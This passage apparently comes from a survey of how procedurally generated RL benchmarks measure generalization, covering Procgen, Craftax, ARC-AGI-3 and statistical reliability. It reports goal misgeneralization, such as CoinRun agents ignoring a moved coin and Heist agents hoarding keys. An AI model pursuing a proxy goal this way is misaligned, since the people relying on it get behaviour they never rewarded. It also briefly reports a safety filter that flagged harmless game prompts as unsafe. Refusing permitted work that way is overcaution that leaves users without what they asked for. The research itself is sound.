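Testing on a single maze can give a misleading picture of replay, which nearly doubled success on 16RoomsFD, while on 16Rooms success was lower with replay than with random sampling. 16Rooms is the only one of the 12 mazes where random sampling beat PLR, and results there varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. Random sampling beat ACCEL on six mazes, however.

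In Dennis and colleagues' 2020 experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled levels never solved Labyrinth or Maze. Here they succeeded in well over half of their attempts, more often than PAIRED's agents had in 2020. The training setups differ, but some of PAIRED's original advantage probably came from a weak baseline.

In *PACE*, random sampling outperformed PLR on Craftax, the reverse of Matthews and colleagues' ranking. Random sampling averaged 27.7 points to PLR's 25.4 and was ahead on 17 of the 20 levels. The paper's new method scored highest, with 31.2.

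Yuan and colleagues tuned their settings on the same mazes and Craftax levels they report as tests, so these levels were not truly held out. This should favor methods with more settings to tune, such as how many levels to store, so it doesn't easily explain why random sampling beat PLR on Craftax. Random sampling used a different learning rate, which might explain that result. The main text and appendix are also inconsistent about some summary scores and about which competing method came second.

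### The same generator, different training data

When two algorithms train on the same 200 Procgen levels in the same proportions, a difference in test return reflects the algorithms. But if each method picks its own levels, the agents train on different data even if they share a generator, so a difference in test return may also reflect the training data.

The generalization gap depends on the mix of training levels used to measure it. Suppose a generator makes 90% open levels and 10% mazes, and replay raises the share of mazes to half. The agent averages 9 points on open training levels and 5 on training mazes, and half a point less on new levels of each kind. With the generator's proportions, its training return is 8.6 and its test return is 8.1, a gap of 0.5. Its average return during replay is 7.0, which makes the gap −1.1 and hides the memorization.

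A test can also be further from one agent's training levels than from another's. Random sampling rarely produces a maze with long corridors, while ACCEL may build many. If the ACCEL agent does better on a hand-designed maze with long corridors, it may be because it practised on more similar levels. That is an advantage of the method, but it doesn't show that the agent learned more from each level.

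There is also no single fair training budget. Matthews and colleagues gave each method the same number of environment steps, while Parker-Holder and colleagues compared methods after the same number of network updates. In Rutherford and colleagues' experiments, robust PLR used twice as many environment steps as ordinary training for the same number of updates, and the robust version of ACCEL used three times as many. The choice of budget can therefore change which method performs better.

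Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by also testing each agent on a random sample of levels from the original generator, as Matthews and colleagues did. Their ACCEL agent with unrestricted swaps collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on its replayed levels, but in 7% on the randomly sampled ones. They suspect that the edits made the levels easier, for example by moving resources closer to the start.

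## Are unseen levels from the same generator truly new?

Testing ProcTHOR's agents only in newly generated houses would have hidden any habits that depend on the generator's rules. A sceptic can raise the same objection to every test that holds out levels by seed:

1. The generator makes both sets of levels, using different seeds.
2. Anything the generator always does therefore holds in both sets.
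3. An agent that relies on this regularity does as well on the test levels as on the training levels.
4. A good test score therefore rules out memorized levels, but the agent may still depend on the regularity.

One reply is that the training levels are a tiny sample of what the generator can make. The generators in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* can make about 10⁸ levels of a game at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty, so 200 training levels cover at most one in 500,000. Very small mazes do repeat, but nearly every other test level combines walls, gaps and enemies in a way the agent has never seen. The test also isn't easy to pass, since CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels struggled on unseen ones.

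Unseen levels from the same generator are new only in the features the generator varies. If enemies appear in different places in every level, a good score on new seeds is evidence that the agent can deal with enemies in new places. Adding more levels doesn't help with features the generator keeps fixed. If the goal is always in the same corner, an agent learns no more about goals in other corners from a million levels than from ten.

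An agent has to rely on some regularities to play at all. In CoinRun, for example, it has to learn that saws always kill the player. The coin is also always at the right-hand end of the level, but an agent can't tell from the levels that this is a design choice rather than a rule of the game. Researchers who care about the difference have to build levels with the coin elsewhere.

### Moving the coin

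In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that heads for the coin behaves identically to one that just heads right, so both get the same score on any number of held-out levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two by moving the coin. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

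The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. Both failures produce a low return, so an evaluator can't distinguish them by return alone.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent heading for some goal or by it following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They define goal misgeneralization as a low return together with a path that the goal explanation fits better. They tried the test on scripted paths in a 20×20 gridworld. A path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random unless it met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical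 in larger environments.

When the researchers randomized the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 levels in a set of 100,000), agents missed the coin far less often in testing. Randomizing it in a larger share of levels reduced the misses further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different training algorithm and almost 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as before. The agent still ran to the end. Its return was nearly the same when they made the coin invisible, so it must have been collecting coins mostly by bumping into them. A little variation in the coin's position during training did fix the problem. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

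An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it often. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a scripted policy that chose at random among three rightward moves. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it got further and passed more coins. In one level, it jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

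They then tried to correct the goal without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. Their company's proprietary method, ACE, used images from 50 test levels to propose two possible goals, and a person picked the right one. The agent then trained further on levels with moved coins, so this was not a zero-shot test. After this training, it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the network that predicts future reward and the part that chooses actions had learned different regularities. The first had apparently learned to associate the end wall with reward, since its predictions were highest beside the wall whether or not a coin was visible. The second had apparently learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

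### Corners, colors and keys

CoinRun's original generator already fixed the coin's position, but for their other experiments, Langosco and colleagues had to add a regularity to a Procgen game. In *Maze*, they always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere in testing, the agent ignored it and went to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner. The agent did better as they enlarged the region, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

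In a second maze experiment, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, so the agent could match either the color or the shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Position could not explain this preference. But it is hard to call the choice wrong, because the agent could not have learned from the training levels whether color or shape mattered. The result is better evidence of what these networks learn easily than of a failure to generalize.

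The third game, based on *Heist*, rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

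The feature that stays fixed during training can be something other than the layout, such as episode length. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left less time for apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes avoided this mistake because it had experienced the later part of the game.

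Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody had designed. An agent in a 3D world had to visit colored spheres in the correct order, and during training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its penalties. The researchers designed many of their other examples to produce such failures, so the examples show that agents can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, but not how often this happens.

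### When the exception is rare

Suppose one training level in 1,000 has its coin in the middle, and an agent that always runs right misses it. The agent's average return is 9.99 instead of 10, so training for average return does little to correct the behavior. But its regret on that level is 10, the highest possible, so a method that selects levels by regret should keep selecting it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops this idea by proving that an agent can come close to the best average return and still pursue the wrong goal, while an agent that comes close to the smallest worst-case regret cannot. In experiments with generated gridworlds, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned wrong goals. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

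The approach still needs a generator that sometimes breaks the pattern. If every level has its coin at the end, an agent that always runs to the right has no regret on any of them, so selecting among them can't expose the problem.

### From generated levels to human-designed ones

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Niels Justesen and colleagues tested whether training on generated levels prepares an agent for human-designed ones. They studied the main components of the human-designed levels in versions of four arcade games, then wrote a generator for each game. The agents played a new generated level in every episode. In one training method, the levels were always at the highest difficulty. In the other, called progressive training, the difficulty started at zero, rose slightly after each win and fell slightly after each loss.

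The researchers tested the agents on 30 generated levels of the highest difficulty and on the five human-designed levels of each game. The table gives their scores on a scale where 0% is a random policy's score and 100% is the maximum possible score. For each game, it shows whichever version of training did better on the generated levels.

| Game | Training | Generated levels | Human-designed levels |
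|---|---|---|---|
| *Solarfox* | Highest difficulty | 66% | 64% |
| *Zelda* | Progressive | 65% | 28% |
| *Frogs* | Progressive | 57% | 0% |
| *Boulderdash* | Highest difficulty | 18% | 10% |

In *Solarfox*, where the agent collects gems and avoids bullets, almost all of the skill carried over to human-designed levels, although this result comes from a single training run. In *Zelda*, where the agent needs a key to leave a maze, the agent lost more than half of its skill. The *Frogs* agent, which has to cross roads and rivers, won 57% of the generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. The *Boulderdash* agent, which digs for gems, did poorly on both kinds of level. Testing only on new seeds would have given *Solarfox*, *Zelda* and *Frogs* fairly similar scores, without showing how much they differed on human-designed levels.

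To see why, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game and compared their structure with the human-designed levels. In *Boulderdash*, every human-designed level was far from all the generated ones. The generated levels resembled caves, while the human-designed ones had a fixed amount of open space. One human-designed *Frogs* level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The agents also lost the other four *Frogs* levels, which looked much closer to some of the generated ones, and the researchers could not explain why. A similar layout is evidently only a rough guide to whether a skill will transfer.

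They also trained agents on four of the human-designed *Zelda* levels and tested them on the fifth. These agents scored 1.91 points there, while the agents with progressive training on endless generated levels scored 0.88. On new generated levels, the agents trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37 and those with progressive training scored 4.51. Training on four human-designed levels therefore prepared agents better for the fifth than training on an unlimited number of generated ones, though neither group came near the maximum of 8.

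### Buying skill with practice levels

François Chollet raises a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets experimenters "buy" any level of skill, which hides how well the system itself generalizes. One of his examples is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough practice data, the table could play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling situations very different from those it had stored.

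He names CoinRun and Obstacle Tower as tests of what he calls local generalization, the ability to handle new samples from a known distribution. He writes that developers can "cheat" by using the level generator to sample as much training data as they like. He also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. A level from a new seed is new only to the system, because the developers already know how the generator builds every level.

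The objection about data applies fully to Crafter, where the agent gets a new world in every episode. It applies less to Procgen, which limits training to 200 or 500 levels, because a lookup table built from so few levels would do badly. Limiting the levels does not address prior knowledge, though, such as the tile size that one team built into its Crafter agent.

Chollet proposes testing agents on variants of a game that the developers have never seen. The agent first trains on the original game, then learns each variant, and its score depends on how much experience it needs to reach a set level of skill. He requires the variants to be different enough that the simplest program that plays the original perfectly does not also play the variant perfectly. By that standard, CoinRun with a moved coin counts as a new game rather than a new level, because a program that always heads right can play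 only the original perfectly. However, developers now know about this variant, so it no longer meets his condition that they have never seen it.

He also prefers handmade tasks. If one program generates all the tasks, a developer might solve them all by working out how that program operates.

### Games built by hand

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applied this preference in a set of 135 small puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a studio of game developers built them. The player sees a 64×64 grid of colored cells and gets no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal. The games contain no words or familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

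To check for novelty, the developers asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games probably had too much in common. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the developers designed them to be unlike the public ones.

They took these precautions because the Foundation believes that training on similar puzzles, deliberate or not, had undermined two earlier benchmarks that used static puzzles. Developers can in effect build their own generator for such a benchmark by asking a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers. They can then train the model on millions of the results. As evidence that such training occurred, the Foundation cites a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' standard color code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned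 the code.

A level's score is the ratio of the actions a typical successful human needed to the actions the model needed, squared, with a cap for unusually efficient play. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore scores 1% on that level. The best model score at release in March 2026 was 0.50%, while people with no special training had solved every game.

Scores then rose very quickly, but they depend on how much of its reasoning the model can keep between moves. In the standard setup, the model keeps only its written notes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI argued for this change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

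| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The July figure comes from The Decoder, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes the November score of 100% as the first perfect one. ARC Prize's standard figure for the same model appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

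The standard setup is the fairer way to compare companies, because every model gets the same interface. The adapted setup is just as relevant to whether a model can handle an unfamiliar game, because it gives the model more memory but no information about the games. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

However, when people write a program around a model to help it play these particular games, the model's score can partly reflect their skill. In one case described in *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built such a program while looking at three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, where much of the skill had come from the researchers, but stayed at 0.0% on another.

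Hand-building the games and keeping most of them secret kept the benchmark difficult for about half a year. The scores can't show how much they depend on practice with similar games. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization, but notes that the games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, unlike most of the real world.

### Five ways to make a test newer

Researchers can go beyond new seeds in several ways, which suit different questions:

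| Method | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Change a correlation | CoinRun with a moved coin | Whether the agent pursues the goal or something that used to go with it |
| Withhold a feature | Obstacle Tower's unseen visual theme | Whether a skill depends on familiar objects or appearances |
| Use a second generator | Robot maps from another algorithm | Whether a skill depends on one style of layout |
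| Use human-made levels | Justesen and colleagues' arcade games, ProcTHOR's outside homes | Whether generated practice prepares an agent for places people design |
| Keep the test secret | ARC-AGI-3's private games | Whether a method works on tasks its developers could not prepare for |

Changing a correlation gives the clearest diagnosis, but the researcher must suspect it first. Shah and colleagues call this a core difficulty, because many features stay fixed during training and nobody can list them all. They suggest a more systematic study that varies the fixed features and counts how many lead the agent to a wrong goal. A generator with adjustable parameters, such as C-Procgen, would make part of this easier. The changed test must also have a right answer, unlike the choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

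Withholding a feature from training can be unfair in a similar way. If a new monster looks like nothing in training and only fire hurts it, an agent can't know in advance to use fire, so failing on the first attempt reveals little about how well it generalizes. The test is more informative when the agent could work out the right response from what it has learned, as with a familiar door drawn in a new style.

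A second generator may share the first one's regularities. If another programmer wrote a new CoinRun generator with different platforms and enemies but still put the coin at the end, an agent that always runs right would pass on both. Likewise, changing the maze algorithm doesn't test whether an agent can find a goal in a new position if both programs put the goal in the same corner.

Designers of platform games often put the goal at the right-hand end, so human-made levels could also preserve the regularity that a researcher wants to remove. Human-made levels are also expensive. The ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to arrive at its 135 games. Smaller sets are cheaper, but with only five levels per game, one odd level can change the average a lot. Developers can also tune their methods to the levels once they are public.

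Hiding the test seeds of a public generator does little to stop developers from tuning their agents to the test, because they can still study every regularity the generator produces. Hiding whole games, as the 2020 Procgen competition did with four, is a much stronger safeguard. Even then, there is a small risk of leaks when a company's model is tested through that company's own servers.

Keeping test games secret also prevents other researchers from using them. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar games, reports results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games because the private ones are not released for general academic use. A program that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on all 25 public games. The Foundation considers these games easier than the private ones and does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress.

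## Do the suites measure generalization, and do they agree?

A test level can be new to an agent and still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A maths exam in very small print has lower construct validity than the same exam in normal print, because each pupil's mark depends partly on eyesight.

In Procgen, MiniHack and similar suites, an agent's return on unseen levels depends partly on how well it carries over skills from its training levels. It also depends on how well the agent recognizes objects, remembers where it has been, finds rewards by exploring, and learns all this within the training budget. A method that improves any of these other abilities can raise the return even if skills carry over no better than before.

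Samvelyan and colleagues write that MiniHack's generated environments ensure the evaluation of systematic generalization, which usually means combining familiar parts in new ways. But the failure of their baseline agents in the large key-and-door room was better evidence of weak exploration than of poor generalization. Küttler and colleagues more cautiously call generated environments "a promising path" toward such tests. Cobbe and colleagues recommend Procgen for measuring both generalization and sample efficiency, but because the number of training steps is fixed, an agent that learns quickly can outscore a slower one that generalizes better.

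Researchers can sometimes isolate one ability by changing one part of a test. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a text description of each game, then the same description plus an image. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did worse with the image, so part of their lower score reflects trouble with images. The Gemini models of the time scored zero on the text game TextWorld because Google's interface flagged harmless prompts as unsafe, so that score reflects the safety filter rather than how well the models play.

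### Higher test returns without a smaller gap

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) lists training and test returns for eight methods on Procgen's easy protocol. (This is a different Jiang from the one who introduced prioritized level replay.) The table shows some of these results. EDE is the paper's own method, PPG is Phasic Policy Gradient, and IDAAC is a version of PPO that separates choosing actions from predicting reward.

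| Game | Method | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BigFish* | PPO | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| *BigFish* | EDE | 27.5 | 22.1 | 5.4 |
| *BigFish* | PPG | 19.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| *Climber* | PPO | 6.9 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| *Climber* | EDE | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| *Maze* | PPO | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| *Maze* | IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

In *BigFish*, EDE's test return is six times PPO's, but the gap between training and test return is almost the same. EDE scores about 18 points more than PPO on both training and test levels, so it may simply have learned the game better. PPG's test return is three times PPO's, but its gap is wider. In *Climber*, EDE plays the training levels much better than PPO, but almost none of the improvement carries over to the test levels. In *Maze*, IDAAC has a far smaller gap than PPO only because it does worse in training.

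The result is different if we compare the share of its training return that each agent keeps at test time. In *BigFish*, PPO keeps 40% and EDE keeps 80%, which makes EDE look much better at transfer. A fairer comparison would stop training EDE when its training return reached PPO's 9.2, then compare test returns. Deitke and colleagues did something similar with ProcTHOR by stopping every agent at 80% training success.

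Jiang and colleagues also checked whether methods that did better in training did better in testing, using the seven methods other than EDE. The two rankings agreed closely in many games, and disagreed mostly in games that the methods had nearly mastered or could hardly play. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in Procgen is still optimization, since even the best agents score far below the maximum on the training levels.

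### Exploration as a cause of poor generalization

Most earlier work tried to improve generalization with better image processing, through regularization or data augmentation. Jiang and colleagues argue that exploration matters too. Exploring a corner of one level may not help an agent in that level, because the best route never goes there, but it may teach the agent something it needs in another.

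They tested this in a 5×5 grid with a table of values instead of a neural network, so image processing could not affect the result. In training, the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in a neighboring corner. In testing, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agents use Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s. One kind of agent explores by acting at random with a fixed probability. The other picks the action with the highest value of

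Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, and c sets the strength of exploration. An action that the agent has tried 4 times gets five times the bonus of one it has tried 100 times.

Both kinds of agent quickly learned the best route in training. In testing, the agents with the bonus reliably found the best route over 100 runs, while those without it did worse and their results varied a lot. This held even with random-action rates of up to 90%. The result was similar when the starting square stayed the same but a wind sometimes blew the agent off course during testing.

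However, the training and test levels share one grid, so an agent that explored thoroughly had already practised on the squares it needed. In Procgen, exploring the training levels never takes an agent into a test level. Jiang and colleagues suggest that exploration could still help less directly. In *BigFish*, an agent that has found one easy way to eat small fish may rarely meet a large fish at close range, and then not know how to escape when a new level puts one there. This is plausible, but the grid experiment doesn't test it. Jiang and colleagues also found that methods that learn from whole episodes generalized better than simple Q-learning, even with basic exploration, so exploration is only part of the explanation.

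### How EDE works and what it achieved

EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) builds on QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of just the average. The range may be wide because the agent lacks experience, or because it can't tell apart two levels that look the same at that moment but turn out differently. Practice can reduce only the first kind of uncertainty, so EDE explores only to reduce that kind.

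EDE separates the two by training five sets of output layers, called heads, on a shared image-processing network. Suppose two heads both predict that an action will return either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The possible returns are far apart, but the heads' predictions match, so EDE adds no bonus. If one head predicts exactly 2 and the other exactly 8, the standard deviation between them is 3, and the bonus is proportional to it. EDE also plays 64 copies of the game in parallel with bonuses of different sizes, so that the agent keeps exploring in some copies after it has learned to play well.

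On Procgen, EDE had nearly three times QR-DQN's median normalized score. A version that explored to reduce both kinds of uncertainty did significantly worse, which is good evidence that the type of exploration matters. On Crafter, a version of EDE based on Rainbow scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow itself. Jiang and colleagues write that they changed only Rainbow's exploration, but their appendix also lists a different way of predicting returns, larger batches and a simpler replay method. Some of the improvement may come from those changes.

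EDE's failures also have different causes. In *Miner*, it scores 1.1 in training and 0.7 in testing, so it never learned the game. In *Heist*, it scores 7.2 in training, about the same as PPO, but only 1.5 in testing. Jiang and colleagues group both games with those they think require long-term planning, but the *Heist* result looks more like poor transfer.

The EDE paper's summary chart shows EDE ahead of every other method by median and level with IDAAC by mean. But when the returns in the paper's table are normalized with Procgen's constants, EDE ranks seventh of eight methods, with a mean of 0.34 compared with 0.50 for IDAAC and 0.31 for PPO. EDE beats PPO in 8 of the 16 games. The table takes the other methods' returns from an earlier paper, for which IDAAC's developers tuned it separately for each game. The chart probably uses different runs.

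### Two games, two rankings

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n methods it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Jiang and colleagues do not report rank correlations between games, but we can calculate them from their test returns. Ranks are in brackets.

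| Method | *BigFish* | *StarPilot* | *FruitBot* |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDE | 22.1 (1) | 49.6 (1) | 25.7 (8) |
| IDAAC | 18.5 (2) | 37.0 (3) | 27.9 (3) |
| DAAC | 17.8 (3) | 36.4 (4) | 28.6 (1) |
| PPG | 11.2 (4) | 47.2 (2) | 27.8 (4) |
| PLR | 10.9 (5) | 27.9 (7) | 28.0 (2) |
| UCB-DrAC | 9.2 (6) | 30.0 (6) | 27.6 (5) |
| MixReg | 7.1 (7) | 32.4 (5) | 27.3 (6) |
| PPO | 3.7 (8) | 24.9 (8) | 26.2 (7) |

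The rank correlation between *BigFish* and *StarPilot* is 0.83 (the squared rank differences sum to 14, and 1 − 84/504 = 0.83). Between *BigFish* and *FruitBot*, the sum is 66 and the correlation is only 0.21. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would have a correlation at least that high about 30% of the time.

EDE alone accounts for 49 of the 66. Without EDE, the correlation between *BigFish* and *FruitBot* is 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.75 between *BigFish* and *StarPilot*. The other seven methods therefore rank similarly in *FruitBot* and *BigFish*, and in *StarPilot* and *BigFish*.

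Random variation could also change the *FruitBot* ranks. All eight scores are between 25.7 and 28.6, and those in second through sixth place are within 0.7 points of each other. The standard deviations between runs are 0.4 to 1.4 points. With five runs each, the 0.5-point gap between PPO and EDE is less than one standard error. EDE is about four standard errors behind DAAC, so it probably does rank low, but it may not be last.

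Unequal tuning is another possible explanation. Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on *BigFish*, one of the games where it came first. Tuning can't explain everything, though, because EDE also scored 13.3 in *Dodgeball*, where the next-best method scored 4.2. Hafner describes each Procgen game as testing a narrow part of an agent's ability. If so, some methods should do well in one game and badly in another, and an average over 16 games will hide these differences.

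### How many training runs are enough?

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much luck affects such comparisons. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller groups of runs at random to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three to five runs. With so few, the median score varied enough to put the algorithms in the wrong order. Reliable medians required about 50 to 100 runs.

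"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single score. A program calculates the range by repeatedly drawing runs at random from each game's results, allowing repeats, and recording how much the overall score changes. The paper also recommends reporting the interquartile mean of all runs, which needs fewer runs than the median to be reliable.

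Another of their measures is the probability of improvement, which is how likely a run of one method is to beat a run of another on the same game, averaged over games. Suppose that on one game, method X scores 5, 7 and 9 in three runs, and method Y scores 4, 6 and 8. X wins six of the nine possible pairings, so the probability is 67%. The measure ignores the size of each win.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to six methods on Procgen, with ten runs per game. The UCB-DrAC paper had claimed an improvement over PLR, but the probability that UCB-DrAC beat PLR was only 40% to 50%. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50% to 70%. A probability of 60% can reflect a real advance if the method helps a lot in a few games, but it doesn't support claiming that the method is better in general.

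Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small tasks, which gave them a nearly exact ranking to check smaller samples against. When every task was weighted equally, bootstrap confidence intervals were unreliable below about 100 runs per task. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands, unless it was well ahead of the others.

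Agarwal and colleagues had found that such ranges work fairly well with ten runs, but they checked the range for one algorithm at a time and pooled its runs over 26 games. Jordan and colleagues required the ranges for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. Ten runs may therefore be enough to describe one method's score, but not to rank eight similar methods.

Procgen's easy protocol takes three GPU-hours per game, so ten runs of one method on all 16 games take 480 GPU-hours, and 100 runs take 4,800. Few labs will do 100 runs, so rankings of methods with similar scores will remain uncertain. Large differences, like EDE's lead in *Dodgeball*, take far fewer runs to detect.

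### Do rankings hold from one suite to another?

The original baselines for MiniHack and NetHack are IMPALA agents, while Procgen's are mostly PPO agents, so the suites have few trained methods in common. The table compares pairs of methods that researchers have tested on at least two suites.

| Methods | Suite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and Rainbow | Procgen | PPO is more consistent, but Rainbow leads in several games |
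| PPO and Rainbow | Crafter | PPO leads on score, Rainbow on return |
| PPO and Rainbow | Obstacle Tower, new seeds | Rainbow leads, 3.4 floors to 0.8 |
| EDE and PPO | Procgen | Each leads in 8 games |
| EDE and PPO | Crafter | EDE leads, 11.7% to 4.6% |
| DreamerV2 and PPO | Crafter | DreamerV2 leads, 10.0% to 4.6% |
| DreamerV2 and PPO | Avalon, basic tasks | DreamerV2 leads, 0.24 to 0.20 |
| PLR and random sampling | Procgen | PLR leads |
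| PLR and random sampling | Craftax | PLR leads in one study and trails in another |

Only DreamerV2's lead over PPO holds without qualification, and it is small in Avalon. The order of PPO and Rainbow depends on the suite and the measure. Different step budgets probably explain some of this, since Crafter's million-step limit favors methods that reuse experience, such as Rainbow and EDE. Findings about exploration don't transfer simply either, since EDE's bonus helped on Procgen but the bonuses that Matthews and colleagues tried on Craftax did not.

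Language models allow a cleaner comparison because the same model can play every game without training. Paglieri and colleagues tested models from 2024 on six games, including BabyAI, Crafter, MiniHack and NetHack. These models are now far behind newer ones, but their results still show how rankings change between games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o averaged 32.6% and 32.3%, and were the best models on BabyAI and Crafter. But in *Baba Is AI*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules, Llama 3.2 scored 44% and GPT-4o 34%, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*. The NetHack scores were too low to rank the models. The models could also see only their last 16 observations, so long games partly tested how well they coped without a longer memory.

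Rankings of algorithms can change even between two versions of one task. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, propose that, at minimum, an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives. They tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Two standard libraries each include a version of Hopper, and neither version is procedurally generated.

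In the first library's version, two algorithms that learn to predict the robot's movement did as well as or better than SAC, a standard algorithm that doesn't predict movement. In the second, they earned no reward, while SAC made some progress. The second robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after it falls over. The researchers removed the early ending from the first version to see if that explained the difference, but only one of the two algorithms got worse. Since rankings differ between two versions of a one-legged robot, it is not surprising that they also differ between a maze game and a dungeon game.

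### Overfitting to a benchmark

Researchers can overfit a suite by keeping whatever ideas raise its scores, much as an agent can overfit its training levels. Taboga and colleagues point out that after a decade of work on game and robotics benchmarks, it is unclear how far the improvements carry over to other fields. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of Atari games. A researcher who picks a subset of games after seeing the results could therefore make either algorithm look better.

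Jiang and colleagues cite some direct evidence of overfitting. In a study by Taiga and others, simple random noise in the network beat specialized exploration methods over the full set of Atari games. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods had been fitted too closely to games with rare rewards. The 2020 Procgen competition guarded against this problem with its four unreleased games.

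Research on other kinds of machine learning is more reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of many competitions that found little sign of serious overfitting, even though contestants had reused the same test data. Widely used benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory predicts. Voelcker and colleagues note that image classifiers mostly keep their ranking on newly collected test images. Reinforcement learning may be more vulnerable to overfitting because methods have many settings, results vary a lot between runs, and a suite may contain only 16 games.

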